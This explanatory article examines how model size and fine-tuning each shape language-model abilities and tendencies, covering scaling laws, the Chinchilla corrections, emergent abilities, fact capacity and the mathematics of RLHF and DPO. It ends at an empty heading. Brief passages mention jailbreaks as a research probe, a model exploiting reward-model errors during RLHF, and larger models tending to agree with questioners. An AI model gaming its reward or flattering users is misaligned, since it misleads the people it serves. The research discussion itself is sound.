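# What model size and fine-tuning each contribute to the abilities and behaviour of language models

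## How language models are trained and what the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what text is likely to come next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers first pretrain a model to predict an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further to answer questions, solve problems and decline some requests. They have also made models far larger over the years. This section introduces the question of how much of a chatbot's abilities and behaviour comes from its size and how much from its fine-tuning. The usual answer is that size gives a model its abilities and fine-tuning determines which of them it shows.

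### Parameters, tokens and pretraining

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and code, comes in versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Models read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Olmo 3's list has about 100,000 entries (Kasy, 2027, *Foundations of machine learning*, Oxford lecture slides). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

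During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a real document, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Olmo 3 was trained this way on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and papers, and then on about 150 billion more, chosen for mathematics, code, reasoning and long documents. The result is a base model, meaning a model that has not been fine-tuned.

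"Scale" is a broader term than "size" because it includes training data and computation as well as parameters. Developers usually increase all three together, so people often attribute the effects of the extra data to the parameters.

Researchers evaluate a base model by its pretraining loss. They take text that the model did not see in training, find the probability it gave each correct next token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The calculation below uses invented probabilities.

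| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I | really | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 10.82, so the loss is 10.82 divided by 4, or about 2.70. A lower loss is better. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.08 and kept the other probabilities the same would score 2.36, and one that gave 100,000 tokens equal probability would score 11.5. Laboratories also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 15, which means that the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice among 15 equally likely tokens.

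The loss depends only on how well the model predicts text, not on whether "chocolate" is true, useful or polite, and a base model only continues text. If it is given "What is the capital of Australia?", "Canberra" is a plausible continuation, but so is "What is the capital of New Zealand?", because quizzes often list such questions together. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* points out that a base model has no notion that anyone has asked it something. If the prompt is instead "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:", "Canberra" becomes by far the most likely next word.

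### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which laboratories also call post-training, is all training after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides it into three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers written by people or stronger models. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but computes it only on the tokens of the answer.

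Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty if its behaviour differs too much from its behaviour before this training.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of human preferences. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

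These methods have become a much larger part of training. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used SFT and RLHF as a finishing step. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, whose training centred on large-scale reinforcement learning. Lambert shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the estimated share for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, while the share for fine-tuning rose from 5% to 55%. These shares don't measure how much each stage contributes to ability, since much of the computing power for fine-tuning goes to generating and grading long attempts at tasks. Still, people were repeating the common summary when fine-tuning took little computing power, and at the largest laboratories it now takes much more.

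### Knowledge, ability and tendency

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to talk only about cooking. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model replies that it can help only with recipes. The user then asks for a dinner menu using produce from the markets of Australia's capital, and the model writes one using produce from Canberra's markets. This shows that the model could have answered the first question, even though it did not.

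Knowledge here means information stored in a model's parameters that some input or procedure can bring out. Ability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, such as a well-written prompt or many attempts. Tendency is what it does in ordinary use, and how often. The cooking model has knowledge of the capital and the ability to answer geography questions, but it tends not to answer them.

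Tendency is the easiest of these to study, because researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times and count how often it gives each answer. Tests of ability can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails might succeed with a different prompt. (Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation.) This problem is worse for knowledge. A base model asked for the capital of Australia may respond with another quiz question, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model whose training data never included the word "Canberra".

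### The common summary as a claim to test

The common summary is that scale supplies knowledge and ability, and fine-tuning selects tendencies. Zhou and colleagues gave the best-known version in *LIMA* (2023). They called it the "superficial alignment hypothesis", using "alignment" to mean fine-tuning a model into an assistant. They wrote that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that fine-tuning teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a little fine-tuning should be enough. To test this, they collected just 1,000 example prompts and answers.

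The idea is still current. Raschka wrote in November 2026 that pretraining gives a model knowledge and fine-tuning lets the model access it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) described the field's many other techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out how little fine-tuning seems to need. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) groups their arguments by which quantity is small. Around a thousand examples can turn a base model into a good follower of instructions. Some methods train added parameters that number less than 1% of the model's own. A carefully written prompt can get a base model to follow instructions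 with no training. Prompting is the strongest evidence of the three because it leaves every parameter unchanged. The other two are weaker than they look, because a small change may still create the ability, just as correcting a single character can make a broken program run.

The summary could be false in two ways. First, fine-tuning might create abilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of examples gave models the right style for mathematics and for questions that take several steps of reasoning, but accuracy kept improving with many more examples. Fine-tuning could also help a model take in and use new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated out the shallow part of what fine-tuning adds, roughly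 a shift in which words the model favours, and gave a base model that part alone. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the model still fell short of the fully fine-tuned one on tests of school mathematics and truthfulness.

A defender of the summary can reply that both results count against it only if an ability that is already present should come out quickly and by shallow means, which nobody has shown. Timing gives another reason to doubt the summary. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. This evidence is weak, because other things changed in those years too.

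The summary would also be false if scale changed behaviour. A larger model picks up subtler cues in a prompt, such as which opinion the questioner holds, so it might agree with questioners more often than a small model given the same fine-tuning. Scale would then have changed a tendency that the summary attributes to fine-tuning.

### Why "relative contribution" has no single unit

Size and fine-tuning interact, so their contributions can't be divided into fixed shares such as 70% and 30%. In an invented example, a small base model scores 10 on a test and a large one scores 20, while fine-tuning raises the small model to 20 and the large one to 60. The larger size adds 10 points without fine-tuning and 40 with it. Fine-tuning adds 10 points to the small model and 40 to the large one. Of the total gain of 50 points, 30 appear only when the model is both large and fine-tuned, so they can't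 be credited to either factor alone.

The choice of measure matters as much. Pretraining loss leaves out fine-tuning by definition. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

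Loss is also not quite comparable between model families, because it depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In the chocolate sentence, suppose another model has no token for "chocolate" and splits it into "choc" and "olate". The second piece is almost certain once the first is there, so it adds almost nothing to the total. The total stays at 10.82 but is now divided by 5 instead of 4, so the loss drops from 2.70 to 2.16 even though the model predicts the sentence no better.

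Benchmark scores count correct answers to a chosen set of problems, so they reflect both ability and the tendency to answer in the required form. User preference measures which of two answers people like better, and they may prefer one that is politer or better organised but reflects no more knowledge. Because RLHF trains for preference directly, fine-tuning will tend to appear very important when a study scores models by preference, but cannot appear to matter at all when it scores them by loss.

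Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose bits as a common unit. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on it. C(T, δ) is the complexity of task T at performance δ, and C(T, δ | θ) is the complexity when the program may also use a model with parameters θ. The difference, C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ), is the information the model holds about the task. Under this definition, the summary becomes the claim that many hard tasks need only a short program when that program can use a pretrained model.

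They tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance, but getting the best performance out of a base model could take anything from megabytes to gigabytes. After fine-tuning, programs shorter by several orders of magnitude reached the same level. Pretraining therefore made the performance possible, and fine-tuning greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. This supports the summary only in part, because a 7-billion-parameter model itself fills about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an addition measured in gigabytes is hard to call superficial. Program length also has limits as a measure. No procedure can compute the true shortest length, so every figure is an upper bound, and the count leaves out the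 computation used to find the program.

Another way to separate the two contributions is to hold the loss fixed and measure how much models still improve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a given base-model loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best score among these models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The figure is a rate of improvement over one period, and the part that the loss does not explain includes the extra computation that newer models use for each answer, so the result does not show that half of ability comes from fine-tuning.

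### The kinds of evidence

Answering this question takes several kinds of study, each suited to a narrower question, because no single number settles it. Scaling measurements show what additional parameters contribute to prediction and to test scores. The mathematics of the RLHF objective shows what RLHF could change even in principle. Experiments that vary size and fine-tuning separately can show how the two interact, and experiments on reinforcement learning test whether a fine-tuned model solves problems that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. The record of released models shows how closely the abilities of finished models have followed pretraining loss in practice, though many things change at once between those models.

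Other experiments test whether fine-tuning remains effective at shaping behaviour as models grow. Researchers also study jailbreaks, inputs that make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse, to find out whether the model still has the refused knowledge. They also read a model's internal activations to look for knowledge missing from its answers, or retrain it briefly to see how fast that knowledge returns.

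## Scaling measurements: what more parameters add

A scaling study measures how a base model's loss changes as the model gets larger or trains for longer. Researchers train dozens or hundreds of models with the same design, body of text and training procedure, varying only the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). They then fit a curve to the models' losses and use it to predict the loss of models too expensive to train as an experiment.

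Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation C for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is roughly 6ND. With a fixed amount of computation, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Much of the early research on scaling was about how best to balance the two.

### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the split between size and data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When data and computing power were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in size:

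L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10^13.

Under a power law, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the loss by the same factor, whatever the starting size. Here, that factor is 0.95. The arrangement of the parameters mattered much less than their number. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so most extra compute should go into parameters. They recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, and DeepMind trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 300 billion as well.

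Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine computing budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. At every budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones saw too few tokens. That best size grew roughly as the square root of the budget. With ten times the budget, both parameters and tokens should grow about 3.2 times, keeping the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

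They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It did worse than Gopher on only 4 of 62 tasks in another collection, BIG-bench. Chinchilla clearly did better despite being a quarter of the size, though part of its lead may have come from a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters).

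Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for short and long runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan and colleagues' result and then correcting one thing at a time. The table gives the exponent a in "best size grows as C^a" after each correction, for one of their two datasets.

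| Procedure | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop that schedule; tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

The last layer, which computes a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, uses a small share of the compute in a large model but most of it in a very small one. Leaving it out of the compute count therefore distorted the small end of the curve. Warmup, the opening period of training in which steps are kept small, lasted so long that small models spent most of their useful training in it. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, changed the exponent by only 0.03.

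Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings. The two explanations overlap, and both rule out the learning-rate schedule as the cause. For about two years, laboratories therefore built models that were too large for their data, partly because of how parameters were counted in models thousands of times smaller.

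### The shrinking gain from size

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" models loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. It reports E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited amount of training data.

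The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the paper's other two analyses pointed to 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They found that margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original fit was poor because the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped too early. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse still.

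The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested how sensitive the original analysis was to various changes and found its advice robust.

The next table applies both sets of constants to models trained on one trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Loss due to limited size (original) | Total loss (original) | Total loss (corrected) |
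|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 2.22 | 2.26 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| 100 billion | 0.07 | 1.94 | 1.97 |

For models trained on a trillion tokens, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.19, and going from 10 to 100 billion lowers it by only 0.09, although the second step adds ten times as many parameters. Perplexity falls from 9.2 to 7.6 and then to 7.0. Each tenfold increase removes a little over half of the remaining loss due to limited model size. With unlimited parameters and the same number of tokens, the loss would still be 1.87.

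The correction lowers the estimated benefit of more data but barely changes that of more parameters. For the 100-billion-parameter model, another tenfold increase in parameters would lower the loss by 0.04 under either set of constants. A tenfold increase in tokens would lower it by 0.09 under the original constants and 0.05 under the corrected ones.

Small differences in loss can matter a great deal. The original formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. In the same formula, limited data accounts for 0.25 of Gopher's loss and limited size for only 0.05, so Gopher's main problem was too little data.

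Predicting loss by adding separate terms for size and data assumes that extra parameters help equally however much data there is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of runs and found that it isn't quite true, because increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. They raised the sum of the two terms to a power k, fitted to the runs. This cut the error in predicting much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. So size and data interact even within pretraining, though much less than size and fine-tuning might.

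A scaling curve is good evidence about models close in size to those the researchers trained, but much poorer evidence about models hundreds of times larger. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. Depending on the dataset, equally good fits disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146 about how much computation a given loss would require. Some of that disagreement arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit, but in an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible still disagreed by a factor of 75.

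### From loss to abilities

Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss, and GPT-3 gave an early and unusually tidy comparison of abilities across model sizes. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI tested them "zero-shot", with only a description of the task, and "few-shot", with some solved examples in the prompt.

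*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose with model size both with and without examples in the prompt, and rose faster with them. This is good evidence for the first half of the common summary, since these abilities came from pretraining and needed only a prompt to bring them out. It also shows that the measured gain from size depends on the prompt, so a researcher who used only zero-shot prompts would have underestimated what the extra parameters added. All eight versions were trained on the same data, which left the largest with far too few tokens by Chinchilla's standard, so the comparison probably understates what 175 billion parameters can do.

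Averages can hide abrupt changes on single tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results. If they were right, smooth loss curves would be a poor guide to what a larger model could do. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, counts 137 emergent abilities in their appendix.

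Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show steady improvement.

Suppose a task's answer is ten tokens long, and the model scores a point only if all ten are correct. In the invented example below, the average loss on those tokens halves with every tenfold increase in model size, which is about as fast as the size term in Chinchilla's formula shrinks. The chance of getting all ten right is e^(−10 × loss).

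| Parameters | Loss per token | Typical probability of the correct token | Chance of ten correct in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The probabilities in the third column rise steadily with model size. But on a test of 100 such questions, the two smallest models would score about 0 and 2, and a researcher might conclude that they lacked the ability and that the 10-billion-parameter model had suddenly acquired it.

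I think the reply succeeds against the claim that something abrupt happens inside the model, at least for tasks like this one.

It does not make the small models more useful, because someone who needs a correct ten-token answer can't do much with a model that gets each token right 67% of the time. Practical ability can improve quickly even when per-token accuracy improves slowly.

Some jumps seem to remain even with better scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. The paper also found that models with equal loss did equally well whatever their size, provided they shared the same data, tokenization and architecture. If that holds generally, parameters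 affect ability only through the loss, and a small model trained for longer can make up for its size.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one benchmark of science questions, the probability of the correct answer rose closely with computation for about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the share fell to about 40%. Suppose a small model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 2% and "Sydney" 1%, while a larger one gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model has learned more about the answer but gets the question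 wrong. A continuous score did not solve this problem, so the 2023 reply can't be the whole explanation.

Prediction has improved since then. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted benchmark accuracy Q directly to computation C, with −log Q = A/C^α. The invented ten-token example has the same form, with size in place of computation. The curve predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation to within 2 percentage points on average, and to within 5.6 points on school mathematics. However, they fitted it only to models that already scored at least 5 points above chance. It therefore predicts how an ability grows once it is visible, but is of little use for predicting when the ability will first appear,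 which was the subject of the original dispute.

### How many facts a model can store

Facts are easier to measure than abilities because researchers can count them. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained and that the models could not have learned it elsewhere. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits of facts, an eighth of the space its parameters take up at two bytes each.

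Capacity in these experiments grew in direct proportion to model size, whereas improvements in the loss shrink as models grow. This is probably because some facts appear in real text much more often than others. A small model already learns the common facts, so extra capacity goes to rarer ones, which matter less for predicting the next token. Capacity is also only an upper limit, since a model stores a fact only if it appears often enough in the training text. Given 64 examples, Chinchilla answered 35.5% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions test, compared with 28.2% for Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on a fifth as much text.

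Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, tried to measure language models' knowledge by having them list it. A program divided three technical fields into ever narrower topics and prompted three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to list everything they could about each topic. The researchers removed duplicates and invalid statements, pooled the three models' lists, and calculated what share of the pool each model had produced.

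| Model | Share of pooled statements | Share of its unique statements judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 27.3% | 81.2% |
| 70 billion | 36.9% | 89.0% |
| 405 billion | 39.0% | 87.7% |

Yang and colleagues read this as a scaling law for knowledge, with diminishing returns, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. The three shares add up to about 103%, so at most about 3% of the statements can have appeared on more than one list. The largest model is very unlikely to have lacked nearly everything the smallest one listed. The study capped the questioning at 15 rounds, and each model probably listed a different sample of its knowledge.

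Later training also changes what a model lists. In the same study, two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters each were compared on probabilistic methods. The general model produced 66.7% of their pooled statements, and the one specialised for code produced 34.0%. That gap is wider than the gap between Llama models that differ in size by a factor of 50, although the two comparisons used different pools. The study shows that larger models tend to produce more statements, and more accurate ones, but it can't show how much more knowledge they contain.

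### Why parameter count is a poor measure of scale

In 2020, an outsider could tell roughly how capable a model was from its parameter count because developers used similar data and designs, but this no longer works.

Developers now train on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A small model costs less per answer, so a company that will run its model billions of times can save money by training a small one well past that ratio. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the examples of OLMo-7B, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, or 17.5 times Chinchilla's ratio, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, reportedly trained on 15 trillion, more than 10 times the ratio. If GPT-3 and OLMo-7B had been trained the way Chinchilla was,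 but each on its actual number of tokens, the corrected formula would give GPT-3 a loss of 2.01 and OLMo-7B a loss of 2.06, even though GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters.

Parameter count is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component chooses a few of them for each token. A model might have a trillion parameters in total and use only 50 billion for any one token. The total indicates how much the model could store, while the number in use indicates how much computation it needs to run. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues mentioned such models with 1.2 and 1.7 trillion parameters but left them out of their comparison of "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

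Data and training methods have improved as well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public training dataset and openly published model recipe. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of old and new datasets and recipes. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses are not comparable when the training data differs.

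With a budget of 10^19 operations, switching to the newer data, from 2025, raised scores as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation would, and switching to the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so their sum explained 88% of the variation in scores. Two models with the same number of parameters and the same training computation can therefore differ greatly in ability because of their training data.

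The exact ratio probably does not carry over to large models. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 operations is enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters, and Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as much computation. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit most from careful filtering, because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also argue that the main value of newer designs, including mixture-of-experts, was to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with tiny models can't measure.

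### Scaling curves without fine-tuning

The loss curves in these studies describe base models, so they don't show any gain from size that appears only after fine-tuning, such as 30 of the 40 points in the earlier invented example. Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuned models of several sizes. This method holds the fine-tuning roughly fixed, so the results apply only to that fine-tuning. The classic scaling laws have no term for reinforcement learning, but researchers have since fitted curves that cover it together with pretraining.

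Most scaling studies also don't measure tendencies, but Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher on two of them, with different results. They generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them for toxic language with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference, so better prediction had little effect on this tendency. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla gave truthful answers 43.6% of the time without examples, and Gopher 29.5%. Better pretraining had made a model more truthful without fine-tuning, though some of the gain may be knowledge, since avoiding a misconception requires knowledge that it is false.

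## Theory: what the RLHF objective can and cannot change

RLHF trains a model towards a mathematical objective, so researchers can work out how a model that met it perfectly would behave. RLHF would change the probabilities of that model's answers, but the model could not give any answer that was impossible before RLHF. This is the strongest theoretical argument for the common summary, but it holds only to the extent that real training follows the mathematics.

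### From example answers to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 with supervised learning, then trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people prefer.

People compare answers because the scores they give to single answers are inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Ranking four answers to the same prompt gives six comparisons.

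The reward model is itself a language model. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), developers remove the layer that computes token probabilities and add one that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. If people preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted probability that people prefer the first answer. If the preferred answer has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are swapped, the prediction is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Adding 100 to every reward would not change the prediction or the loss, because both depend only on the difference. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting all the rewards so that the example answers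 had an average reward of zero.

A reward model reflects disagreements among the annotators who labelled its training data. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, according to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022).

### Reward minus a penalty

In the last stage, the language model answers many prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise

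average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, a copy made before this stage. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the answers that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the model in training gives more probability to answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises each unit of divergence.

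Papers often call π₀ the base model, but in RLHF it is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

OpenAI added the penalty to stop the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model. A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the language model's answers close to those. Korbak and colleagues give another reason, which would apply even with a perfect reward. Without a penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, so a model asked for a poem would always write the same one.

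### The model that would maximise the objective

One formula describes the best possible result:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which goes as follows. Rearranging the formula gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

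Training cannot change the first term, because Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards. The second term is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence about which answers to favour.

The formula also lets developers skip the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which uses the rearranged version, in which a model's own probabilities determine the reward. Z(x) is the same for both answers in a comparison, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, developers can then train the language model directly on people's comparisons with the same kind of pairwise loss. DPO has the same theoretical optimum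 as RLHF, so the limits that follow from the formula apply to both.

The main limit is that the formula multiplies the starting probabilities. An answer with a starting probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative frequencies. For any two answers a and b, the odds change like this:

new odds of a over b = old odds × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β).

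Fine-tuning can interact with model size because it multiplies the odds of an answer. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a question with probability 1% and a large model with probability 10%, and that the reward multiplies the odds of the right answer by 20 in both. The small model rises to 17%, a gain of 16 percentage points, and the large one rises to 69%, a gain of 59. The large model gains more from the same fine-tuning because it started with better odds.

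The limit applies only to RLHF, which starts from π₀. Supervised fine-tuning comes earlier and has no such penalty, so it could have introduced new information.

### A worked example

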